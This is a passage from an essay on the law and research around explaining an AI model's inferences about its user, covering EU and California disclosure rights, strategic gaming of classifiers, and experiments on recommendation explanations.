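The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

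The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. However complex the system is, the explanation has to show her which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If Ruth had the same right, the assistant could tell her that without the cancelled lunches its estimate would have been 0.55, too low for it to write the draft.

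The word "actually" means that if CK's real credit profile differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency would have to explain the difference. A plausible rationale unrelated to the real decision would therefore not satisfy the law, though the judgment does not provide a technical test for spotting one.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a controller that makes this claim cannot decide for itself to withhold the disputed information. It must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and might still keep the formula from CK. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access when it would expose a business secret.

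### Objections to the right

These rulings help critics who think existing law already does what Wachter and Mittelstadt want. The GDPR also requires controllers to process data fairly, keep it accurate and use it for stated purposes. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that fairness has mostly meant keeping people informed, that companies write their own purposes, often vaguely, and that the rules on accuracy and relevance seem to apply only to input data. I think the critics are now largely right about important automated decisions, where people can demand an explanation and contest the result. They are less convincing about an assistant's many small actions, because no European rule clearly requires a provider to show that an everyday inference is reliable before acting on it.

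Trade secrets were a bigger obstacle in 2019 than they are today. Wachter and Mittelstadt feared that the EU's trade secrets directive might protect inferences as well as the models that produce them. But the directive's preamble says that it should not affect people's rights of access to their data, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out blanket refusals. Delay may now be the greater problem. An Austrian court found against the agency in October 2019, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract, and even fewer would do so over an unwanted draft.

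Another objection is that an inference is a kind of opinion, and a law that makes a company defend its opinions of people may restrict its freedom to form and express them. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. This objection would be stronger in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. A duty to explain why an inference is "acceptable" might fail for the same reason. It would be easier to defend a duty to tell Ruth what the assistant has recorded about her, because the company would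 only have to state a fact.

It is also doubtful whether the proposal would work for assistants that run on language models. A credit agency predicts one thing, default, and can test its predictions against what borrowers later do. A general user model can produce almost any sentence about a person, so nobody can justify each one beforehand. A provider could instead justify broad kinds of inference, test a sample of each, and stop the system from recording any other kind. That seems feasible for inferences about workload or taste in music. It would be harder for motives, where even the user may not know the right answer.

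### What the GDPR requires of an assistant now

A provider must tell Ruth, without being asked and usually in a privacy notice, its purposes, its legal basis for using her data, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirms that data a controller generates itself fall under Article 14, which covers data obtained from somewhere other than the person concerned. Article 14 requires the controller to name the categories of data, generally within a month of obtaining them. The notice should therefore mention that the assistant estimates workload and stress, not only that it reads calendars. The notice doesn't have to include individual conclusions, such as that Ruth is overloaded.

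She has to make an access request for that. The controller normally has a month to reply, and must give her an understandable copy of the personal data it holds. This should include a stored sentence such as "Ruth is overloaded", and probably the score of 0.78, because it records the strength of that inference. A false reply would break the law. But if the system kept no record of the inference after writing the draft, the controller may have nothing to give her. Even a full reply could easily arrive weeks after Friday's deadline.

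Ruth can have inaccurate data corrected and can sometimes object to the profiling. If a decision about her falls under Article 22, she can also ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The controller must tell her about such decisions in its notice and explain their logic if she asks.

The European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025 that would change these rules, but it is not yet law. The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that they want to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

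The Commission's proposed change to access requests might affect Ruth most. It would let a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer might accuse a worker of this if she wanted evidence for a dispute. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on a German news site, reports a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

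### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems on top of the GDPR. Its special rules for "emotion recognition systems" in most cases do not cover an assistant that infers its user is stressed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

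Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention biometric data, but in its 2025 guidelines the Commission interprets it as covering only inferences from such data, in line with the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Under this interpretation, the ban covers inferring emotions from how a person types but not from the text they write.

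Three workplace assistants might all conclude that Ruth is anxious about Friday, one from her messages, one from the rhythm of her typing, and one from her voice. The ban would probably cover the assistants that use her typing or voice but not the one that reads her messages, even though her messages might well reveal more about her feelings than her typing does. This gives developers a reason to prefer text, which most assistants already use.

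Her actual assistant uses the times of her edits. A record that she saved a file at 00:40 doesn't reveal the distinctive way she types, though a lawyer could argue that edit times are biometric because they record behaviour. It is also unclear whether being overloaded is an emotion. The Act's preamble lists states such as anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as fatigue.

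Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the "deployer", the organization using a legal emotion recognition system, to tell people that the system is in operation, but not what it concluded. Under the Act, people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. If Ruth bought a home assistant that read her face through a webcam, it is uncertain whether anyone would owe her this notice, unless the company running the service counted as a deployer. The provider would still have to make clear that she was dealing with an AI system if that was not obvious.

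### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act is closer to a duty to explain. It applies when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

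The high-risk list includes systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits. A tool that only drafts emails isn't on the list, but the system might well count as high-risk if the employer used the same estimate to give Ruth's projects to someone else.

For now, Article 86 has little practical effect, because it is hard to see which systems it could cover until the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an online copy of the relevant articles,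 does not postpone Article 86 itself, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Under the transitional rules, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use before the delayed date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Few AI assistants are likely to stay exempt for long, because they change so often.

The same amendments changed who enforces the Act. The EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include assistants sold by the leading AI companies. Complaints about access to personal data still go to the data protection authorities.

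### California

California addresses inferences more directly. Its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 counts as personal information any inference that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes, abilities or similar traits. The Act covers businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use. Since 2023 employees have also been able to use its main rights against their employers, so Ruth could use them if she lived in California.

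*What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) argues that the Act protects consumers less than this definition suggests, because some rights, such as the right to delete, cover only information that a business collected from the consumer. Ruth never told the assistant she was overloaded, so a business might claim it could keep that conclusion even after deleting the calendar entries it came from. The right to correct inaccurate information, which voters approved in 2020, does not have this limit.

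In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in Opinion No. 20-303 that the right to know includes inferences that a business generates internally. The right applies if the business drew the inference from the kinds of information listed in the Act and used it to create a profile of the consumer, even if the underlying facts were public or came from another company. The business doesn't have to reveal its methods, but if it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it must be able to show that the inference is one. The opinion does not bind the courts, though they usually treat such opinions with respect.

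The condition about profiles may cover only some of an assistant's inferences. A stored sentence about Ruth's workload that the system uses whenever it decides whether to help looks very much like part of a profile, but a guess that affects one draft and then disappears may not be part of one.

California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business must notify people before using it, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the system processed their information and what role its output played in the decision.

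The employment category includes the assignment of work. If an employer's software automatically took a project away from Ruth because it rated her as overloaded, the employer would have to give her notice and, if she asked, an explanation. The rules are narrower than *SCHUFA* in one respect. They do not apply if a manager understands the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to reject it. In Europe, a score can count as an automated decision if the person using it relies on it heavily.

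### What Ruth could find out about the draft

The duties depend on which part of the disclosure Ruth wants. Assuming that the draft is the only thing the assistant produced, and that the provider stores its inferences, she could expect roughly this:

| Part | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Categories or sources in the notice; copies on request | Categories in the notice; copies on request |
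| Inference | Type in the notice; "overloaded" on request | "Overloaded" on request if it is part of a profile |
| Confidence | Probably on request | Probably on request |
| Evidence link | Underlying records on request; the link itself is uncertain | Underlying records on request; the link itself is uncertain |
| Decision rule | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Decision to stay silent | Stored records about her on request; no clear duty to explain | Stored records about her may be available on request; no clear duty to explain |

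The gap at the bottom of the table exists because an unsent draft is not a significant decision. It does not change Ruth's rights, pay or access to a service, and she decides whether to send it. The GDPR requires controllers to explain the logic of automated decisions "at least" where Article 22 applies. That wording leaves room for a wider duty, but the Court has not established one for ordinary help. Ruth therefore has no clear right to learn that the assistant drafts emails whenever its confidence exceeds 0.6, or that it held back two meeting suggestions because it inferred she was busy.

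The legal position would be less certain if the assistant sent the email automatically. If Ruth were a freelancer, a message to her client could change the terms of a contract, and she could argue that the assistant had made a decision with legal effects for her. The provider would answer that she had authorized the assistant to write on her behalf. A clear record of what she had authorized, and an explanation before the email was sent, would protect both sides better than arguing about Article 22 afterwards.

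The inference would matter most if someone else used it. Suppose the employer's system gave Ruth's manager the same sentence from her user model that produced the draft, "overloaded", and the manager relied on it heavily when refusing her a promotion. Under *SCHUFA*, producing that inference could itself be an automated decision, and Ruth could demand an explanation of how the system reached it.

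## When disclosure lets users or providers game the system

Ruth could also use an explanation of an inference to change it. If she learned that her employer's system had classified her as overloaded because of her late-night edits, and that she had lost a promotion as a result, she could keep working at midnight but save her files in the morning. Her score would fall while her workload stayed the same. She would be gaming the system, which means getting a preferred result by changing the signals it uses rather than the fact those signals are meant to indicate.

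### A published rule and the response to it

Computer scientists study this problem with a model called strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as "admit" and "reject". In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a game in which a designer publishes a classifier and each person can then change the information it uses about them. People do so if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The designer wants to sort people by what they were like before they changed anything, so she has to choose the rule with their response in mind.

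In their opening example, a school might want to use the number of books in a child's home in admissions, because it is a good predictor of success at school. But parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose that Ruth's employer uses the assistant to assign work. Employees who edit files late on at least five nights in a fortnight count as overloaded and get no new assignments for a week. Assume that five is the right cutoff, that the week's relief is worth 1 to each employee, and that the effort of faking a late night, by setting an alarm and saving a file at midnight, cancels out 0.5 of that benefit. If employees are willing to fake late nights even when they would just break even, each is willing to fake up to two. Anyone with three or more real late nights can then reach five, including people who are not overloaded.

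The employer could raise the threshold to seven. Employees with three or four late nights would then have to fake more late nights than the relief is worth, so they wouldn't try. The rule would again pick out exactly the people with five or more, but those with five or six would have to fake late nights to qualify.

| Real late nights | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passes at a cost of 1 | Fails | Fails |
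| 4 | Passes at a cost of 0.5 | Passes at a cost of 1 | Fails |
| 5 | Passes free | Passes at a cost of 0.5 | Passes at a cost of 1 |
| 6 | Passes free | Passes free | Passes at a cost of 0.5 |
| 7 | Passes free | Passes free | Passes free |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of passing. If equal numbers of overloaded employees have five, six and seven late nights, the burden is 0 at a threshold of five, about 0.17 at six and 0.5 at seven. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, this burden rises whenever a designer gains accuracy by guarding against gaming. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which often means choosing an intermediate threshold.

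The burden may also be unequal. Suppose faking a late night takes a colleague with a new baby 1 unit of effort instead of 0.5. If she has five real late nights and the threshold is seven, she would need 2 units of effort to gain a benefit worth 1, so she gives up even though she is overloaded. Milli and colleagues also examined about 300,000 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple model of the effort needed to raise a score, a lender that raised its threshold to guard against gaming would therefore widen the gap in burden between the two groups.

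A published rule can still work. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their assumptions about the effort gaming takes were partly wrong. But the method needs a rough estimate of how much effort it takes people to change each signal, and for some patterns of effort, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. If Ruth can have another program save a file at midnight, faking the signal takes her almost no effort, so no threshold will work and her employer would need a different signal.

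### Gaming, improvement and steering

People can also respond to a rule by changing the fact it is meant to measure. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, imagine a program that estimates someone's health from his food purchases and fitness tracker. Exercising and eating well would improve both his health and the estimate, but buying carrots without eating them and strapping the tracker to his dog would improve only the estimate, which is gaming.

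In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which rules encourage real improvement. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, students gain more by cheating than by studying. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so the teacher can announce the grading scheme and students who want the best grade will study.

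Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on both marks, more than an hour of study adds to either. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a designer can encourage a kind of effort if and only if people cannot do better on the measured features by switching to effort she does not want. They also prove that whenever any reasonable rule works, a simple weighted sum of the features does too.

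Disclosure can therefore change behaviour for the better. If Ruth learns that cancelled lunches count as a sign of overload, she may start taking lunch, and her score will fall because she is getting more rest. But a bad rule can encourage harmful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry that if a child welfare system counts using food stamps as a sign of risk, families may avoid them. Similarly, if employees learned that counselling appointments raised their overload score, some might stop going.

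Ruth might also change her signals to get better service from the assistant. Suppose she bought it herself, enjoys working at midnight, and is tired of drafts that ask for more time. She starts saving her files in the morning, and the drafts stop. This fits the definition of gaming, but "steering" is more accurate, because she has not cheated anyone and the assistant now does its job of offering help she wants better.

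A user who steers an assistant with disguised signals may cause it to act on them in ways she doesn't want. The assistant may now infer that Ruth goes to bed early and book her a call at 8 a.m. It would be better for her to tell it "I'm working late by choice", as the Tempo system lets its users do. Users who can correct an inference directly have little reason to fake the evidence for it.

### When gaming is a serious objection

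How much gaming matters depends mainly on whether the user and the system want the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a message can be informative even if sending it takes no money or effort, and in their model it can convey more when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. When Ruth tells her assistant that she isn't overloaded, she has no motive to mislead it. If she tricked it into drafting an email, she would get a draft she could have asked for, so a provider that refused to explain the draft for fear of gaming would protect nobody.

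Ruth's employer has a better argument, because each week of relief for her means more work for her colleagues. Even so, a manager could talk to people who seem overloaded, which would be harder to game than a count of midnight edits.

The objection is strongest when an inference restricts the user or protects someone. Some chatbots estimate whether a user is under 18 and limit what younger users can see. If a chatbot told a 14-year-old that it had inferred his age from his questions about homework, he could stop asking them. A bank's assistant might block a payment because the transfers didn't match the customer's usual pattern, and a thief who learned that pattern could imitate it. Someone at risk of suicide might want to avoid a response that involves other people, and a list of the phrases that trigger it would show her how.

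In these cases, the risk usually comes from disclosing the list of signals. The teenager will notice that the chatbot has restricted his account, so hiding the reason does little to stop him. An adult mistaken for a teenager needs to know the reason to get the error fixed. The bank can tell its customer that the payment looked unusual and ask her to confirm it by phone, which would be harder for a thief to do. The crisis case is more delicate, because a user who expects the assistant to raise an alarm may stop confiding in it. The assistant can still say that it is worried about her without listing the phrases that prompted this.

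If the provider demands stronger evidence of adulthood because teenagers have learned to sound older, more adults will have to produce an identity document. Milli and colleagues describe this social burden, and keeping secret the signals its age check uses may be one way for the provider to reduce it.

### Do people change their behaviour to shape what they get?

All these arguments assume that people who learn how a system works will act on that knowledge. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

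The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they also randomly divided everyone into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the third no information. In reality, the player drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so better or worse recommendations could not explain any difference in how the groups behaved.

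Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. The group given no information fell about halfway between. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 quick skips and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls. People told that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

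A sceptic could say that participants took "we pay attention to likes" as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group used the like and dislike buttons less, although its instructions never mentioned them, and that the promise of recommendations changed behaviour even though it included no information about how the algorithm worked. These are good answers, but one result fits their account less well. If people were adapting to get better recommendations, the information should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have been following habits from services like Spotify, or trying to help with the research.

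Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted more of it. Others used private browsing or kept several YouTube accounts. Over ten attempts, ChatGPT classified an average of about 47% of the answers as clearly strategic. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so the true share could easily be well above or below half.

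The experiment told people which signals counted, not what the system had concluded about them, and only a few songs were at stake. It is still fairly good evidence that a sentence or two about signals can change what people do. Much of the change looks like steering, since people wanted the system to understand their taste. But steering can still mislead a developer who treats behaviour as a plain record of preferences. Ruth might accept a mediocre draft because she wants the assistant to keep offering drafts, or dismiss a good one because she fears getting ten more. She would also be doing legibility work, the effort of making herself easier for the system to interpret.

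### Secrecy as a defence

Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish four ways to game an algorithm. People can avoid it, as drivers do when they take back streets on New Year's Eve to miss police checkpoints. They can change their behaviour, as with the uneaten carrots, or give false information, such as the wrong income on a tax return. They can also flood the system with misleading data. In 2016, after a rumour that police were using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock, more than a million users checked in there to hide the real protesters.

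Designers can respond by revealing less, collecting more data, making the model more complicated, changing it often, or relying on traits that people cannot easily alter. These countermeasures have drawbacks too. For instance, an assistant that collected more data to catch fake midnight edits would have to watch Ruth more closely. Bambauer and Zarsky think that gaming is everywhere and will often make decisions less accurate. But they weigh autonomy, accuracy, fairness between groups, and wasted effort without ranking them, so their article is not a general defence of secrecy.

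Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that the threat is much narrower. To game a system, a person must know which features count and roughly how they combine, be able to change them, and find it worth the effort. They give the example of an employer that prefers tall people for stacking shelves. An applicant who learns this cannot make herself taller, but she can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. Fooling an algorithm can even correct its mistakes, as when a job applicant changes the name on his application to get past a system that has learned racial bias.

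Cofone and Strandburg also argue for partial disclosure. Suppose a parole system predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, as a stand-in for whether he will commit a violent crime. Disclosing this lets the public object that arrests are a poor measure of violence, without showing prisoners how to lower their scores. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think organizations should generally disclose what their systems predict. Organizations can often list the features their systems use too, without the weights, as banks and credit bureaus do.

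Under this approach, Ruth's employer could tell her, "We estimated that you are overloaded, using your calendar and edit history", without revealing the five-night threshold. It could also disclose where the training data came from, which Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, considers essential to meaningful transparency. If the data came mostly from people who work regular office hours, the system might mistake night owls for overloaded workers. Knowing the source of the data would let Ruth raise this objection without helping her game the system.

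Cofone and Strandburg's argument is less reassuring for assistants because it relies partly on how hard it is to work out how a complicated model combines its features. Users can experiment with an assistant all day, while someone applying for parole gets very few chances. If Ruth could see her score fall from 0.78 to 0.71 after deleting a single edit, she could work out much of the rule by trial and error. Where people have a motive to cheat, disclosing a live confidence score may therefore be riskier than disclosing the inference.

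People can also learn rules that were never officially disclosed. Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan all doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to share tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A secret rule may therefore favour people with useful contacts or the most time to experiment.

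Partial disclosure can also make it hard for users to correct a wrong inference. A chatbot might treat a mother as a child because she asks about her son's homework. If it tells her only that it estimated her age from her conversations, she won't know to explain that the homework is her son's. She needs another way to prove her age, and an auditor should be able to check the exact signals the chatbot used, much as European regulators and courts can examine a disputed trade secret.

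Another option is to publish the rule and check for cheating. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) presents the risk of an audit as a neglected way to discourage gaming. Suppose that Ruth's employer keeps the threshold at five, checks one claim in ten, and imposes a penalty of 6 on anyone who faked a late night, which makes the expected penalty 0.6. An employee with four real late nights would then expect to lose 1.1 in total by faking a fifth and gain only 1, so faking would no longer be worthwhile. Employees with five real late nights would not need to fake anything, though some would have their files inspected.

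### When the provider games the explanation

Organizations can also exaggerate the danger of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the easiest systems to game often rely on weak evidence, which is also what providers would least like to reveal. If Ruth's employer counts midnight edits because they are easy to track, secrecy stops her from faking them, but also from pointing out that they measure workload poorly. Before accepting secrecy, one should ask whether the provider could use better evidence.

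A provider that does explain itself can choose the explanation that suits it. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how explanations can work as dark patterns, which are interfaces that deliberately trick users for someone else's benefit. One of its examples is the phrase "This recommendation is based on factors such as...", which could mention harmless factors and leave out a sensitive one, such as the user's relationship status. In Ruth's case, "based on factors such as your calendar" would be true even if her late nights accounted for nearly all of the score.

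In other examples, providers use the explanation to sell things. A map provider could justify a route by pointing out that it passes shops the user has visited, or a shop could explain one recommendation by displaying several more products. Providers can also make explanations tiresome on purpose. They could bury them in a profile page, write them in technical language, cover the main content with them until the user turns them off, or start a countdown on a booking as soon as the user opens an explanation. They could also refuse to explain why they recommended a product until the user had bought it.

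Chromik and colleagues described how these tricks could happen but did not measure how common they were or how well they worked. The digital rights group CDT (2026) has since listed 37 dark patterns that could appear in AI chatbots, including default settings that collect and keep as much data as possible with little transparency about its use. That list also describes possible designs and hypothetical effects, so it does not establish how often users encounter them. Explanations can also mislead people without anyone intending it, for instance by leading users to overestimate what a system can do, and *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) distinguishes these cases from dark patterns.

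Empty explanations may satisfy people when little is at stake. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. An unsent draft is a small matter, so Ruth might well accept "I wrote this to help with your schedule" without noticing that it explains nothing.

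A provider could end up with misleading explanations just by testing which ones users like. Suppose that Friday's meeting and Ruth's late nights both contributed to the draft, but the late nights mattered far more. Suppose also that in a trial, 80% of users keep the feature on when the assistant mentions a meeting, and 55% do when it mentions their late nights. A company that picks the wording that keeps the most users will mention meetings. Each explanation would be true but would leave out the main reason, even though nobody at the company had decided to deceive anyone.

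The employer had the same problem with midnight edits. User approval is a sign that an explanation is good, but the company has found a way to raise approval without improving the explanation. It could avoid this by deciding what the explanation must contain, such as the inference and the evidence that contributed most to it, before testing which wording people understand best. The test should ask users what they think caused the draft, because asking whether they feel reassured would favor reassuring wording whether or not they understood it. If the company withholds some signals to prevent fraud, it can say so, so that users at least know the explanation is incomplete.

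## Experiments on explaining recommendations, ads and agents' assumptions

Before testing whether an explanation works, researchers have to decide what it should achieve. The longest-running work on this concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or products. Like Ruth's assistant, they act on guesses about a user, though usually about her taste rather than her state of mind. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve. For the email that Ruth's assistant drafted, they might look like this:

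| Aim | What it means | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Showing how the system works | She learns that late edits and cancelled lunches led to the draft |
| Scrutability | Letting users tell the system it is wrong | She can reply "I'm not overloaded" |
| Trust | Raising confidence in the system | She worries less about letting it read her calendar |
| Effectiveness | Helping users decide well | She sends the email only if a later deadline would help |
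| Persuasiveness | Getting users to accept the suggestion | She sends the email |
| Efficiency | Helping users decide quickly | She makes up her mind in ten seconds |
| Satisfaction | Making the system easier or more pleasant to use | She enjoys working with it |

One explanation can rarely serve all of these aims. "You keep working past midnight, so you need more time" might persuade Ruth to send an email she later regrets. Adding that she could keep the deadline and drop an appendix would help her decide well, but make her less likely to send the email. A full list of her edits would be more transparent, but take longer to read. Transparency can also lower trust if it reveals that the assistant relied on a crude count of midnight edits.

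An explanation can help someone choose well without revealing how the system chose its recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which might be just what a viewer needs to know, although the system picked the film because people with similar ratings liked it. So evidence that explanations improve decisions does not necessarily support disclosing inferences.

### Selling a film and helping someone choose one

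Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl reported the classic early experiment in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They worked with MovieLens, a website that uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much someone will like a film. They showed 78 users 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film.

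A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best, averaging 5.25, compared with about 4.5 when there was no extra information. Telling users how often MovieLens's predictions for them had been right did almost as well. Some explanations did worse than none, including a complicated graph that plotted each similar user's rating. Mentioning a favourite actor persuaded some people strongly and others hardly at all.

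All these numbers measure persuasiveness. In a follow-up with 210 users, the researchers could not establish that explanations helped people choose better films.

In *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested whether explanations help readers judge a book accurately or just promote it. They hid a recommended book's title, showed the reader only the explanation, and asked for a rating. The reader then rated the book again after looking at detailed information about it, which stood in for reading it. If the two ratings matched, the explanation had given an accurate impression.

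The 34 participants saw three kinds of explanation: the type of bar chart that had done so well on MovieLens, a list of words from the book's description that matched the reader's profile, and a list of the reader's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The bar chart led people to overrate books by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. With the other two, the average error was close to zero. This is probably because the system recommends books that similar readers liked, so the bar chart looks favorable for almost any book it recommends.

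An average error of zero can hide large individual mistakes. If one reader overrates a book by two points and another underrates it by two, the average error is still zero. Even the better explanations in this experiment predicted people's later ratings only modestly well, but the explanation that had been most persuasive was still the least informative.

Tintarev and Masthoff used a similar before-and-after measure in four studies of films and cameras. Contrary to their expectation, tailoring descriptions to the features each person cared about made people's judgements of the items less accurate, though it may have increased satisfaction. In the last study participants watched the films, so the result does not depend on using reviews as a substitute for watching them.

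For an assistant, the equivalent test would record how useful Ruth expects the email to be once she has read the reason for it, then compare that with how she feels a week after sending it. Counting how many drafts people send is quicker, but it measures only persuasiveness.

### How much explanation people trust

People's trust in a system can depend on whether it has just disappointed them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient markers. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 learners one of three explanations with their grades. The shortest said only that this was the grade they had received from their peers. The middle one described how the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy. The longest added the individual grades and showed how the algorithm had adjusted them.

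Learners had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted a learner as disappointed if her own grade was more than two points above the one she got. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, came out like this:

| Explanation | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Procedure and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system most when they read only about the procedure. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. Learners did report understanding the system less well with the longest explanation than with the middle one.

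The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one designers often draw from it, that a medium amount of transparency is best. The groups were small, and the gap in the middle row closed partly because satisfied learners trusted the system less than they did with the short explanation. The middle explanation was also the most flattering, because it presented the algorithm as a remedy for unfair marking without showing any grades that might cast doubt on this. The short explanation was misleading, because the grade was not simply what the learner's peers had given her, so the people with the highest trust in the table had an inaccurate idea of how the system worked.

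Unlike most others here, the study has the advantage of real stakes, since the grades counted towards a course certificate. An unrequested email about being overloaded is also likely to surprise Ruth, and Kizilcec's results suggest that explanations matter most when people are surprised.

Explanations can raise trust even if they are empty. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier experiment, which tested empty reasons, to software. Thirty people used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutrition needs.

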